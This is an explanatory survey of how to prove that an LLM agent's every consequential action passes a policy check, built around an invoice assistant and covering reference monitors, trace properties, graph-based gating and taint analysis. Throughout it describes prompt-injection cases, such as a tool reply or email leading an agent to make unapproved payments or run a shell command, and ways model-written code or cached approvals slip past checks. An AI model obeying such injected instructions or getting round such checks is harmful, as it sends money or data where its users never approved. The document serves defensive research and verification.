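# Proving that every consequential action of an LLM agent passes through a policy check

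## What complete mediation requires of an LLM agent

An LLM agent combines a large language model (LLM) with ordinary software that acts on the model's output by searching the web, editing files, sending messages, running programs or paying bills. Complete mediation is a much older idea from operating-system security. Applied to an agent, it means that each consequential action, even one that looks routine, takes effect only after a policy check has allowed it. An action is consequential if its effect outside the agent matters to the policy. Payments, sent messages, deletions and disclosures of private data usually qualify.

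Testing can show that an agent breaks this rule, but not that it never will. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) makes this point about benchmarks of known attacks, and notes that adaptive attackers got past twelve recent defences. Researchers have therefore looked for proofs, using static analysis (which examines a program without running it), taint tracking and information-flow control (which follow data from where it entered), and type systems (which restrict what a program can express). How much any of these methods proves depends on exactly how the property is defined, and the informal version above combines several requirements without distinguishing them.

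### The agent loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) describes agents as models that call tools in a loop on a user's behalf. A program called the harness runs the loop. It builds a prompt from the user's request, everything that has happened so far and descriptions of the available tools, then sends the prompt to the model. The model returns text. If the text contains a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and some arguments, the harness parses the call, runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns an answer instead of a call.

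The model affects the world only through the harness or a program that the harness started. Nobody can prove that a large model will always follow a policy, but the harness is an ordinary program, so a proof can start there.

The loop also creates the main threat, prompt injection, in which the model obeys text in its data as an instruction. This can happen because the prompt mixes the user's request with emails, web pages and tool results, and models do not reliably separate instructions from data. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel agent that queries a compromised flight-search tool. A note in the tool's reply contains an instruction to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker, and an undefended agent may well comply.

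Take an invoice assistant at a small company. A clerk gives it the supplier register and the week's ledger and asks it to deal with the invoices in the inbox. It has five tools:

| Tool | Ordinary use | Consequential actions |
|---|---|---|
| read_email | Fetch messages from the inbox | None intended, though displaying a message may load a remote image and so reveal to the sender that someone opened it |
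| search_web | Look up a supplier or a bank | Disclosure, because the query goes to an outside company |
| pay_invoice | Transfer an amount to an account | Payment |
| send_email | Write to suppliers or to the clerk | A message in the company's name, and disclosure of whatever it contains |
| run_python | Add up totals, convert currencies | Whatever the Python process has permission to do, including deleting files, opening network connections and calling the bank |

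The company's policy has two rules. First, the clerk must approve every payment, and the account number must come from the supplier register or the clerk, never from an email. Second, ledger figures may not leave the company.

### The reference monitor

The principle took shape when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, found that existing defences kept outsiders out but did little against a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run his own programs. An agent under prompt injection is in much the same position, because it holds valid credentials and someone else chooses what it does with them.

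The panel built its approach on the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to any program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it. It must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it on every reference, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly and that nothing bypasses it.

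Anderson concluded that any programs exempted from the check become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. He applied this to GCOS III, an operating system running on Honeywell hardware. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the supervisor program, which handled input and output on the user's behalf, mostly ran with that confinement switched off. So the hardware failed the second requirement. The supervisor could not serve as the reference monitor either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. An agent harness has a similar problem if it runs model-written Python inside its own process, with its own bank credentials. That Python is exempt from the check, so it belongs to the security apparatus and would have to be verified, but the model writes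 a different program each time.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Published lists of its components can be incomplete. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control layer that authorises agents' actions, lists three components: the part that puts actions into a standard form, the decision engine and an append-only log. It excludes tool implementations and agent frameworks. But it also assumes that the endpoints that execute actions follow the decisions. Because the guarantee depends on this, those endpoints belong in the trusted computing base too.

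Putting a language model in the trusted computing base is a bigger concession. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a probabilistic monitor might correctly refuse unauthorised access 99% of the time, which leaves attackers the remaining 1%. Such errors are separate from mediation, because a system can check every action and still decide some wrongly. *AgentBouncer* (2026), for example, intercepts system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, and evaluates each one before the kernel executes it, so a denied operation never takes effect. An LLM decides the requests that AgentBouncer's preset profile does not cover.

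Three years after Anderson's study, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle under the name complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule covers initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, so a harness that retries half-finished payments after a crash must check the retries too. Saltzer and Schroeder also asked designers to be sceptical of any scheme that gains speed by remembering the result of an earlier check. Zhang and colleagues apply the same rule to agents, requiring a check on every attempt, not only the first. *AgentBouncer* takes the kind of shortcut Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. It caches its LLM's decisions for the rest of the run and can extend permission for one resource to everything below a parent resource. This may be fine where nothing in the run can change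 whether an action should be allowed, but reading a hostile email halfway through could change that.

Complete mediation does not guarantee a good policy. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) notes that the reference monitor concept specifies where enforcement authority sits and what structure it needs, but not which approvals or evidence an action should require. An invoice assistant whose policy allows every payment can still satisfy complete mediation. The monitor is also distinct from the harness. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats the enforcement point as a logical mediator that may sit outside the harness, in a protected part of it, or across several services, as long as the agent's logic cannot rewrite it.

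### The property as a statement about traces

Suppose an observer who misses nothing writes down, in order, everything relevant that happens in one run of the assistant: each "allow" from the check, each effect on the world, and each event that cancels an earlier allowance. That list is a trace. Let C be the set of consequential effects. Complete mediation holds on a trace t when:

> For every position i where t[i] is an effect e in C, there is a position j < i where t[j] is "allow e", and no event between j and i ends that allowance.

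The same e appears twice because an allowance for a payment of €1,200 to one supplier does not cover a payment of €9,800 to another. So e has to include the account, the amount and anything else the policy depends on. An allowance may end because the payment it covered has gone through, the clerk withdrew the allowance, it expired, or the agent has changed so much that the permission no longer fits. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) develops this last case. In its model, a grant lists the changes that leave it valid, and the monitor suspends the grant when any other change occurs, even if the next action would have been harmless.

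*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a similar condition for access control: at every step of a trace, the requester must already hold the rights that the operation needs in the state just before it. This version looks up authority at the moment of the operation. Agents need the longer version with j and i because minutes or days can separate a check from its effect, as when the assistant schedules a payment for Friday. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* warns that a check at the tool gateway cannot by itself make delayed execution safe.

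A single trace is enough to judge whether that trace satisfies the property. If an unapproved payment has gone out, the violation occurred at a definite point in the trace, and nothing that happens later repairs it. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider calls such policies safety properties and shows that they are the only ones a mechanism can enforce by watching execution and stopping it. He describes such mechanisms as automata. The automaton for complete mediation needs to store only the set of outstanding allowances. It adds e on "allow e", removes e when the allowance is used up or cancelled, and rejects the trace if an effect in C occurs that is not in the set. Judging what an outsider could infer from the assistant's messages, by contrast, requires comparing several runs.

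*Kairos* (2026), a security layer for agents, accepts Schneider's limit for any monitor that can only release or refuse, and responds by holding an effect back until the moment it would become irreversible. The point at which an action "takes effect" therefore needs careful definition. An email waiting in a staging area that the monitor controls hasn't been sent, so the check can still come in time.

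Forbidding more runs can never break a safety property, so an assistant that refuses every request satisfies complete mediation. Dongol makes the same point about his own criterion and concludes that someone must check task completion separately. A monitor's log also can't prove complete mediation, because a monitor observes one run at a time and only the actions that pass through it. If the assistant can make payments that bypass the monitor, those payments are missing from the log, and the log shows no violation. Proving that every possible run satisfies the property therefore requires reasoning about the program itself, which Schneider assigns to compilers and theorem provers rather than to monitors.

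### Four conditions

The trace statement is about effects in the world, but a proof covers only a program and a list of actions that somebody wrote down. Together, four conditions make the proof apply to those effects, and each can fail while the other three hold.

*Coverage* requires that the list C contain every effect that matters. Suppose the designers of the invoice assistant classify search_web as a read operation and attach no effects to it. The model then searches for a supplier's name together with the exact sum the company owes, which sends a ledger figure outside the company. Every effect on the list went through the check, every label was correct and every approval matched its action, but the list did not include searches as disclosures. Dongol explicitly excludes search engines run by the attacker from the scope of his theorems because the query may contain the user's data. Coverage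 also depends on the level at which actions are described. Christodorescu and colleagues note that some browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, a level at which it makes no sense to write a policy about payments.

*Gating* requires that every path to a listed effect pass through the check. Suppose payments are on the list and pay_invoice consults the check each time, but the designers left the bank's access token where run_python can read it. Generated code can then call the bank directly, so gating fails even if the check itself is correct. Dongol's framework, which comes with about 31,600 lines of machine-checked proof, does not prove gating but lists it as one of seven assumptions about the deployment. A harness satisfies the assumption if it executes every call and fetch itself and checks each one first, but an agent with an unmediated browser violates it. In *Proof-Carrying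 Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) address this by running the agent in a sandbox where the contract's tools are its only channel to the world. Without some such isolation, a check inside pay_invoice covers only the payments made through pay_invoice.

*Labelling* requires that any error in the information the check receives about an action be on the safe side. Suppose this time that run_python is properly confined. The assistant uses it to add up what the company owes a supplier, and the harness records the total as an ordinary number with no connection to the ledger. When the model puts the total in an email to the supplier, the check finds nothing secret in the text and allows the message, which goes out unchanged. This satisfies the trace statement, because an "allow" came first. But the "allow" rested on false information, so the company's rule was consulted without being enforced.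 *PACE* (2026) explains why this happens in general. Tracking would need every transformation to preserve the label, and agents keep crossing boundaries that are opaque to the tracker.

*Binding* requires that the actual effect be the one the check allowed. Suppose the clerk approves a €1,200 payment to a paper supplier, and the harness records this as permission for one pay_invoice call. Before making that payment, the assistant reads an email from another registered supplier containing an injected request for €9,800, and the model calls pay_invoice for that amount. The check lets the payment through because there is an unused approval and the account number is in the register. The paper supplier's payment then fails because the approval has been used. Dongol proves a leak of this form for an agent whose user approves the use of a tool for sending replies. When the user approves the exact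 arguments instead, the injected call goes through only if it would send the same reply she approved.

Each of the four failures left the other three conditions intact, so no three of them imply the fourth. In practice the borders can blur. If pay_invoice also emails a payment notice to the supplier and nobody declared it, coverage has failed; if it pays a different account from the one in the call, binding has. Zhang and Zhang handle both with a single premise. They write Req(a) for the effects that the monitor has verified as requested in action a, and Eff(S, a) for the effects that a really produces when the agent is in state S. Their theorem rests on the chain

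Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B,

where P is the authority active at that moment and B a ceiling that the user fixed in advance. The monitor can test the middle inclusion at run time, and the last holds because the monitor clips P to B. The first is an obligation on whoever builds the monitor, and an unnoticed change to a tool can break it. Complete mediation is a further premise, as is a monitor that the agent can't control. Given all of these, no protected effect exceeds a ceiling that the user set. The proof is a few lines long, and nearly all the difficulty is in the premises.

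### Labels and what they contribute

A label is a mark on data that records who may read it or who may have influenced it. In the simplest scheme for influence there are two labels, trusted and untrusted, with trusted below untrusted. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets their join (written ⊔), the lowest label that is at least as high as both:

trusted ⊔ trusted = trusted
trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
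untrusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

The labels "trusted" and "untrusted" form a two-element lattice, with trusted below untrusted. A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound, called their join, and a greatest lower bound. Data built from several inputs gets the join of their labels. Secrecy labels work the same way, with public below secret. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early system, ADEPT, that applied this rule by giving each output file the highest classification among its inputs. In the invoice assistant, an account number from the register is trusted and an amount from an emailed invoice is untrusted, so a payment reference that the program builds from both is untrusted.

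Taint tracking carries labels from inputs to everything computed from them. It mainly serves the labelling condition, whereas mediation in the strict sense requires coverage and gating. Even if a perfect tracker labelled an account number as coming from an email, the label would not help if generated code could call the bank without the label being checked. Gating also depends on labels, because a perfect gate that receives only an account number and an amount cannot determine where either came from. Failures in deployed agents suggest that labels deserve the attention they get. Christodorescu and colleagues marked which security principles each of eleven real attacks had violated. They marked secure information flow for most of the attacks and complete mediation for only a few, including the theft of data through Microsoft Copilot. They chose the attacks to show variety and the marks are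 their own judgement, so the proportions are only suggestive.

Data can influence an agent's actions through explicit or implicit flows. In an explicit flow, the program copies data or computes on it, as when an account number moves from an email into a pay_invoice call. In an implicit flow, the data affects which branch the program takes or which action the agent chooses. For example, an email asks for early payment of an outstanding invoice, and the assistant calls pay_invoice with the account from the register and the amount the clerk supplied. Every argument is trusted and none came from the email, but the assistant would not have made the call without it. Implicit flows can also leak secrets. If the assistant answers "yes" or "no" depending on whether the company's balance exceeds €50,000, the reply reveals something about the ledger even though it is a fixed word. Joining the labels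 of the arguments misses both of these implicit flows. Excluding explicit and implicit flows altogether leads to noninterference, the property that changing inputs an observer is not allowed to see does not change anything the observer sees.

This kind of label records only possible influence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes influence from support, because a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. So neither a trusted nor an untrusted label shows whether the amount on an invoice is correct.

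An analysis is sound if it never passes a program that can break the property, though it may reject safe programs. For labels, soundness means never marking data as trusted when an untrusted source could have influenced it, and never marking data as public when it could depend on a secret. Saltzer and Schroeder give a practical reason to prefer errors in this direction. A mechanism that grants permission explicitly tends to fail by refusing access, which people notice quickly, while one that lists what to forbid tends to fail by allowing access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. In security terms, a check fails closed if it refuses whatever it cannot decide. This can block many safe actions. For example, a sound analysis that models run_python only as a tool accepting any string of code has to assume that each call might make a payment, disclose data or delete it, and must reject the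 call unless something else limits what the process can do.

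## Static analysis of the program around the model

Gating suits static analysis best of the four conditions because it concerns the paths through a program, and the harness developer fixes many of those paths before the model produces any text. Graph search can then determine whether any path, including those no test has exercised, reaches a payment without passing through the check.

### Gating as graph search

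In several agent frameworks, the developer lays out an agent's work as a graph of steps. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts a graph in a common format from programs written for four of them: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. Each node has a kind, such as entry, exit, tool, model call, router or human review, and each tool node lists the tools it may run. An edge from one node to another means execution can pass directly from the first to the second.

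The invoice assistant could have a workflow of seven nodes:

| Node | Kind | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| start | entry | read_email |
| read_email | tool | route |
| route | router | clerk_approval, pay_invoice, send_email |
| clerk_approval | human review | pay_invoice, send_email |
| pay_invoice | tool | send_email |
| send_email | tool | end |
| end | exit | nothing |

The router sends invoices to the clerk and suppliers' questions straight to send_email. To save the clerk some work, a developer has added a shortcut from the router to pay_invoice for invoices under €100. This breaks the company's rule that the clerk approves every payment.

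Agentproof's gate-coverage check takes a list of sensitive tools, deletes every human-review node and its edges from the graph, and searches what remains from the entry. If the search reaches a sensitive tool, the check fails. In this example, the only sensitive tool is pay_invoice and the only human-review node is clerk_approval. With clerk_approval deleted, the search still finds the path start → read_email → route → pay_invoice, which the tool reports as evidence. Once the developer redirects the edge from route to pay_invoice so that it leads to clerk_approval, the search can reach only send_email and end from route, and the check passes.

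The proof is short. Let H be the set of gate nodes, S the set of nodes that run a sensitive tool, and Reach(G − H) the set of nodes that the search finds after the deletion. The check passes exactly when

Reach(G − H) ∩ S = ∅.

If some path to a payment avoided every gate, it would remain after the gates were deleted, and the search would find it. So when the check passes, every path to a payment goes through a gate. The search visits each node and edge at most once, so its running time grows linearly with the size of the graph. Agentproof's structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on a synthetic graph of 5,000 nodes.

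However, an action can pass through a gate without being permitted. If a bug sent refused invoices on to pay_invoice, the graph would look the same, because it already has an edge from clerk_approval to pay_invoice for approved invoices. The graph also contains no amounts or account numbers, so it can't show which payment the clerk approved.

A loop can also let one approval cover several payments. Suppose the developer adds an edge from pay_invoice back to itself so that the assistant can pay a batch of invoices. Every path still meets clerk_approval before the first payment, so the gate-coverage check passes, but the second payment has no approval of its own. To catch this, the search must track the approvals and payments so far on each path. A simplified version of the automaton for outstanding allowances can do this with three states: no unused approval, one unused approval, and violation,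 which it enters when a payment occurs with no approval left.

The analysis then searches over pairs made of a node and an automaton state, a construction known as the product of the graph and the automaton. In the batch workflow it finds the path

start → read_email → route → clerk_approval → pay_invoice → pay_invoice,

on which the second payment is a violation. Seven nodes and three states give at most 21 pairs, so for a fixed rule the cost is still linear in the size of the graph. The search follows every branch, including branches that the router would never take in practice, so it can raise false alarms but can't miss a violation that the graph allows.

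Agentproof implements the product construction, but its rule language has no operators that refer to the past, so a developer can't write "an approval came before this payment". The nearest available form requires that after each payment, an approval follows before the next payment. On its own, this rule is too weak, because the first payment can go out before any approval and the automaton signals a violation only at the second payment. A run with a single unapproved payment therefore passes. One of the example policies in *Agentproof*, for approving software deployments, has this form. The rule is enough when combined with the gate-coverage check, because the check guarantees an approval before the first payment and the rule guarantees a fresh one before each later payment.

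A related analysis, *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), looks for feedback loops that can repeat costly or state-changing actions without an effective bound. A bounded loop can still break the clerk's rule. If the batch were capped at ten payments, nine of them would still lack an approval.

Xavier and colleagues tried their checks on 18 workflows of between five and twelve nodes. Five (27%) had structural defects, such as a dead end where normal-priority emails silently stopped, and ten (55%) failed the human-gate policy. These figures don't measure how common such defects are in deployed agents, because the team wrote the workflows itself and deliberately included known mistakes. Some of the ten probably didn't need a human gate, since their tasks were low-risk. The human-gate check is also cruder than gate coverage because it tests only whether the workflow contains any human-review node,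 so the invoice workflow would pass it with the shortcut still in place.

### Getting the graph right

A proof about the graph carries over to the program only if the graph was extracted correctly. Xavier and colleagues define a correct extraction as one in which every node is a real step, every step has a node, and an edge exists exactly where the framework permits a transition. For gating, the dangerous errors are omissions, because a missing edge can hide a path that bypasses the policy check. An invented edge causes at most a false alarm.

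Misclassified nodes can be dangerous too. The LangGraph extractor recognises human-review nodes by looking for "human" in the name, so it would treat a genuine review step called manager_signoff as a model call and give the developer a false alarm. More seriously, it would treat a step called humanise_reply, which only rewrites text, as a gate. The check would then delete that step and miss any unapproved path through it. The extractors recovered every node and edge in 27 test cases, but these were small stubs written against the frameworks' interfaces, and nobody has measured how well the extractors work on real programs. Some frameworks also let a workflow change while it runs, in which case the proof covers only the old graph.

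Agent programs are hard to analyze largely because developers declare the connections between agents and tools instead of writing them as function calls. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that can search the web and hand work over to an operations agent, which can send email. The developer puts the email tool in the operations agent's tool list, declares the handover in the research agent's constructor and sets an option that requires approval for every email. The framework connects these at run time, so no line of the program calls the email tool. An ordinary call graph, which records which functions call which, therefore misses the tool access, the handover and the approval requirement.

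AgentFlow instead has rules for what such declarations mean in each of five frameworks. Its graph records a possible transfer of control as a triple (a, g, t), where a is an agent, t is a tool or another agent, and g is the control policy that guards the transfer, or ⊥ if there is none. For the email tool, g is the approval option. The ungated routes to a sensitive tool are the chains of transfers that end at the tool with ⊥ at every step. Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 real agent programs and found 238 cases in which untrusted input could travel through prompts to a privileged tool. This was a bug search, so it doesn't prove that a program with no findings is safe. The guard node also records only that the developer requested approval. The analysis relies on the framework's code to wait for that approval, so the code stays in the trusted computing base.

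Graph methods are least useful for the plain agent loop, whose graph has a model node, a tool node that can run any of the five tools, and an edge back to the model. The gate-coverage check correctly reports that the model can reach pay_invoice, and the only remedy is to put a gate between the two nodes. It is then easy to prove that every call passes through the gate, but the gate alone must distinguish good calls from bad ones, which requires information about where the arguments came from.

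### Following data through the code

Static taint analysis applies taint tracking to source code. The analyst names *sources*, where untrusted data enters; *sinks*, where it could do harm; and *sanitizers*, operations that make data safe for a particular sink. The analysis then looks for any route from a source to a sink that avoids the sanitizers. In the invoice assistant, the text returned by read_email is a source and the account argument of pay_invoice is a sink. A sanitizer could look up the supplier in the register and use the account number stored there, so that the bank receives the company's own copy of the number.

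The analysis uses a summary of which of a function's inputs can flow to which of its outputs, so that it doesn't have to re-analyse the function at each call. For a function that extracts an account number from an invoice, the summary would be a single flow, from the invoice's text to the returned number.

*Agent Audit* (2026) is a scanner for agent programs in Python. Its sources include function parameters and the results of model calls, and its sinks include functions that evaluate code, start programs or query a database. It follows data within one function at a time. When it finds a sanitizer, it multiplies its confidence in the finding by 0.2 instead of ruling the flow safe or unsafe. One of the sanitizers is Python's isinstance, which checks a value's type. An attacker's account number is a valid string, so a type check would not enforce the company's policy. These choices are sensible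 for a tool that ranks possible bugs for a human reader, but a proof would have to follow flows across functions and show why each sanitizer is sufficient for its sink.

### What happens at a model call

An analyst or a program can read ordinary code and summarize how its output depends on its input, but the source code around a call to a language model doesn't show how the output depends on the prompt. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, note that mature scanners treat the model's output as opaque and never mark it as a taint source, so they lose any flow that passes through the model. This is serious because the output may be code or a tool call. In one vulnerability in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, the model turned a shell command in an attacker's message into a call to the execution tool, and the assistant ran the command.

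The sound summary of the model is that every input may affect every output, so if any part of the prompt is untrusted, everything the model returns is untrusted as well. For the invoice assistant, this marks every argument of every tool call as untrusted from the first email onwards. The conclusion is correct but not much help, since it is the same for a carefully built harness and a careless one.

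PRISM, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, tries to do better by classifying what models do with their inputs. They collected 8,119 pairs of a prompt variable and a model output, using prompts reconstructed from Python programs on GitHub. From these they built 25 labels along two dimensions. One is how much of the input survives, from exact copying through paraphrase, summary and a bare decision such as "yes" down to nothing. The other is the form of the output, which may be prose, structured data or something executable. Four labels mean that the input doesn't show up in the output: the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability, or refused. Call this set N, and let L(p) be the labels of a variable p. Then

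reach(p) holds exactly when L(p) ⊄ N,

and the analysis marks the output as tainted if at least one tainted variable satisfies reach(p).

Three language models from different families assigned the labels by majority and agreed well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). About 7% of the pairs had only labels from N, so there was something to gain over assuming that everything flows. Xu and colleagues then took 353 combinations of a variable and a dangerous sink, of which human reviewers had judged 110 to be real flows:

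| Method | Share of its warnings that were right | Share of real flows found | F1 (combined score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume everything flows | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Ask a language model directly (best of four) | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM (best of four) | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

PRISM is the best of these for a developer hunting bugs. A proof, however, requires finding every real flow, and only the crude assumption finds 100% of them. PRISM missed about seven of the 110 real flows. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the misses to the step that traces the output through the program, which was performed by a language model, and the rest to wrong labels. They state that PRISM is sound only relative to its labels, and the labels are not fully reliable. Of the 30 combinations in which the variable was labeled "Ignored", four were real flows to a dangerous sink.

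Even better labelling might not close the gap, because an attacker isn't limited to plausible values. The labels come from running each prompt with a plausible value and comparing the output with that value. A model that ignores the footer of a normal invoice may well follow instructions placed in the footer, and a label based on the normal invoice would then be wrong for the attack. The test on six patched OpenClaw vulnerabilities, where PRISM classified all twelve versions correctly, has the same limitation. After each patch the model ignored or refused the attack, but that doesn't show it would ignore every rewording of the attack.

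A proof should therefore use the all-to-all summary, which means that any sanitizer has to come after the model. In the invoice assistant, ordinary code must replace or check the account number in the model's output before the payment goes out. This code is short, and a taint analysis can handle it. The model's output can still determine which supplier's account the code looks up, but this is an implicit flow, which this kind of analysis does not follow.

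### When a library summary is wrong

The harness also calls more code than anyone wants to analyse in full. Even a "hello world" program in Java can depend on 3,000 classes. Taint analyses therefore rely on handwritten summaries of that code, and their conclusions can be no more reliable than the summaries. If the invoice assistant cleans up account numbers with a library function whose summary omits the flow from its argument to its result, the analysis treats the function's output as trusted even when the account number came from an email. It then wrongly reports that no email can determine where money goes. If a function has no summary, the analysis must either assume every possible flow, which produces false alarms, or assume none, which is unsound.

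*Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, Amazon Web Services, 2026) uses a language model to write the summaries, then checks them with a method that doesn't rely on the model being correct. A proposed summary Φ is sound when it contains Ψ, the set of flows that can really occur in the function (Φ ⊇ Ψ). Computing Ψ takes a lot of computation, so the checker starts from the most general summary, in which every input flows to every output, removes the flows in Φ, and tries to prove that each remaining flow is impossible.

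The worked example is a Go function, ProcessReq, that takes a logger and a web request, writes the request to the log, and returns an error if the request was empty. The language model proposes a single flow, request → log. The checker must then rule out three others: request → result, log → result and log → request. The result is always either nothing or a fixed error message, so no data can flow into it, which rules out the first two. For log → request, the checker works out the loosest summaries of the functions called by ProcessReq that would still exclude this flow, then checks each summary. The complicated parsing function can have the most general summary, which needs no proof, so the checker never has to trace data through it. For the logging function, an analysis of which pointers can refer to the same memory shows that it never modifies the request, which completes the proof.

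Kishor and colleagues generated 97 summaries covering 2,535 methods in six Go codebases, and proved them sound for 93% of these methods. For another 2%, the proof succeeded but the code used a language feature that could invalidate it, and for 5% the checker couldn't complete a proof. The 93% is less impressive than it looks because for more than 2,000 methods the language model had proposed the most general summary, which is sound by definition. Two codebases supplied nearly all of the methods, and in one of the small ones, a database called badger, only 36% of the proofs were free of caveats. The running times show the practical gain more clearly. Without summaries, the taint analysis of three of the codebases had not finished after 30 minutes. With them, analysis and checking together took under four minutes for each, excluding the time to generate the summaries. The summaries caused no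 new false alarms.

The theorem covers only explicit flows, not what ProcessReq's result reveals about whether the request was empty. It assumes that the program has no data races and doesn't manipulate memory unsafely, and that the existing summaries for Go's standard library are correct. It also assumes a complete call graph, which is hard to obtain for an agent.

### Calls that the source code does not name

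In many programs, the line that makes a call doesn't determine which function runs. *Dynamic dispatch* chooses among several implementations of a method according to the object it is called on. *Reflection* lets a program find functions or fields by names that it computes while running. For dynamic dispatch, Kishor and colleagues check each summary against every implementation in the application, so their 97 summaries cover 2,535 methods. The resulting proof applies only to that application and has to be redone if a developer adds an implementation. Kishor and colleagues recommend rerunning the checker after every change. The pointer analysis can't fully model reflection, so the checker flags the affected proofs as conditional.

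Agent harnesses choose tools in this way. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, traces how LangChain looks up the tool name from the model's output in a table and runs whatever it finds there. LangGraph and LlamaIndex do much the same. A sound call graph needs an edge from that call to every tool the table could contain. If the source code fixes the table at five tools, the analysis can simply add five edges. If plugins or a remote server fill the table at startup, the edges can't be determined from the source code, and an analysis that includes only the tools found there is unsound.

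Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, shows how much this obscures in practice. His analyser, AgentSecGraph, found 23,866 security-sensitive operations in 67 agent repositories. It could connect 41% of them to a possible source of outside influence and saw signs of a guard, such as an allowlist or a path restriction, near 13%. Results varied widely by type of operation:

| Operation | Possible source found | Possible guard found |
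|---|---|---|
| Any sensitive operation | 41.15% | 12.88% |
| Writing files | 84.14% | not stated |
| Deleting files | not stated | 51.29% |
| Calling external tools | 11.28% | 1.37% |

Cui's analysis is local and he does not claim that it is sound, so his figures do not establish that 87% of sensitive operations are unguarded or that external tools are rarely exposed to attackers. The analysis can miss guards in other parts of the program and tools registered at run time, which may explain the low figures for external tools. A visible guard may also be inadequate, and an operation without one may be harmless. Of 22 behaviours that Cui reproduced by hand, one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure and 20 had adequate protection under the conditions he tested.

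### What audits of runtimes and frameworks found

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, examined the code that sits between the model and the machine in OpenClaw. They collected 446 published security advisories with the vulnerable code for each, wrote rules based on the 229 advisories from before April 2026, and tested the rules on the 217 that came later. The rules extend two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL:

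| Scanner | Later advisories detected with standard rules | With the added agent-specific rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The improvement is large, but the scoring was generous because any warning in a file that the fix later changed counted as a detection. On the live codebase, each extended scanner produced more than 3,400 warnings, and in a sample of 25 from each, three (12%) were correct. Of CodeQL's 104 standard queries, 21 did not finish within four hours each on OpenClaw's 16,433 files, including the queries for command injection and forged requests. So the full taint analysis that a proof would need did not scale, at least in this configuration.

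Many of the new rules flag a dangerous operation in a function that contains no matching guard. This is a rough, local version of the gate-coverage check, and it can both raise false alarms and miss real faults. The scanner may raise a false alarm if the guard is in a helper function elsewhere. If the function makes a payment before checking permission, a rule that accepts a guard anywhere in the function will miss the late check, which Zhang and colleagues list among the faults that matter. A proof needs the stronger condition that every path to the operation passes through the check first, which compiler writers call dominance.

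The rules worked best on mistakes that follow a recurring pattern in code. Standard Semgrep found none of 15 advisories about following symbolic links, which are file names that point elsewhere, and the extended version found 13. A rule can also detect missing authorization when other parts of a program call a named permission function and one handler doesn't. The extended CodeQL detected 15 of 18 advisories in that class. Other authorization mistakes are harder to detect. For example, a handler may let a user open someone else's conversation when the code doesn't specify who owns each conversation. Such code looks the same as correct code unless someone writes down the intended policy. The same is true of incomplete lists of forbidden commands, and the extended scanners found at most half of those.

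A static analyser can't supply that policy, and the popular frameworks don't enforce one by default. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payments company Stripe's agent toolkit. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent may use, and they commonly check that arguments have the right type. By default, none checks each call and its specific values against a policy and blocks the call if it isn't allowed. LangChain's callbacks can observe a call but can't reliably veto it. Stripe's toolkit offers a list of permitted actions and restricted access keys, but within those limits its public code passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote server, which may check more. This behaviour is documented, and Mellafe Zuvic reports it as a gap to fill, not as a vulnerability. The integrator,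 the developer who builds an application on top of the framework, is therefore responsible for complete mediation.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the consequence with a simulated merchant account, where LangChain's default dispatcher let through a tool call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. He then placed a check called ScopeGate in front of the tools and gave it a list of verified accounts, and it refused the same call. An early version of ScopeGate refused any amount above a ceiling but mistakenly allowed a payment of NaN ("not a number"), because NaN is never greater than anything. A gate-coverage check would have passed this version because every call went through the gate.

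ScopeGate's list of verified accounts is useful only if the model can't change it, so Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from model output, directly or indirectly. Static taint analysis suits this requirement, even with the crude summary for model calls. The model's output is the source, the policy store is the sink, and the analysis has to show that no path connects them. Treating everything the model returns as untrusted does no harm here, since none of it should reach the policy store. In the invoice assistant, the proof would show that no tool writes model output to the supplier register. It would have to cover run_python, which can write to the register file unless something outside the program prevents it.

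## Taint tracking inside the agent loop

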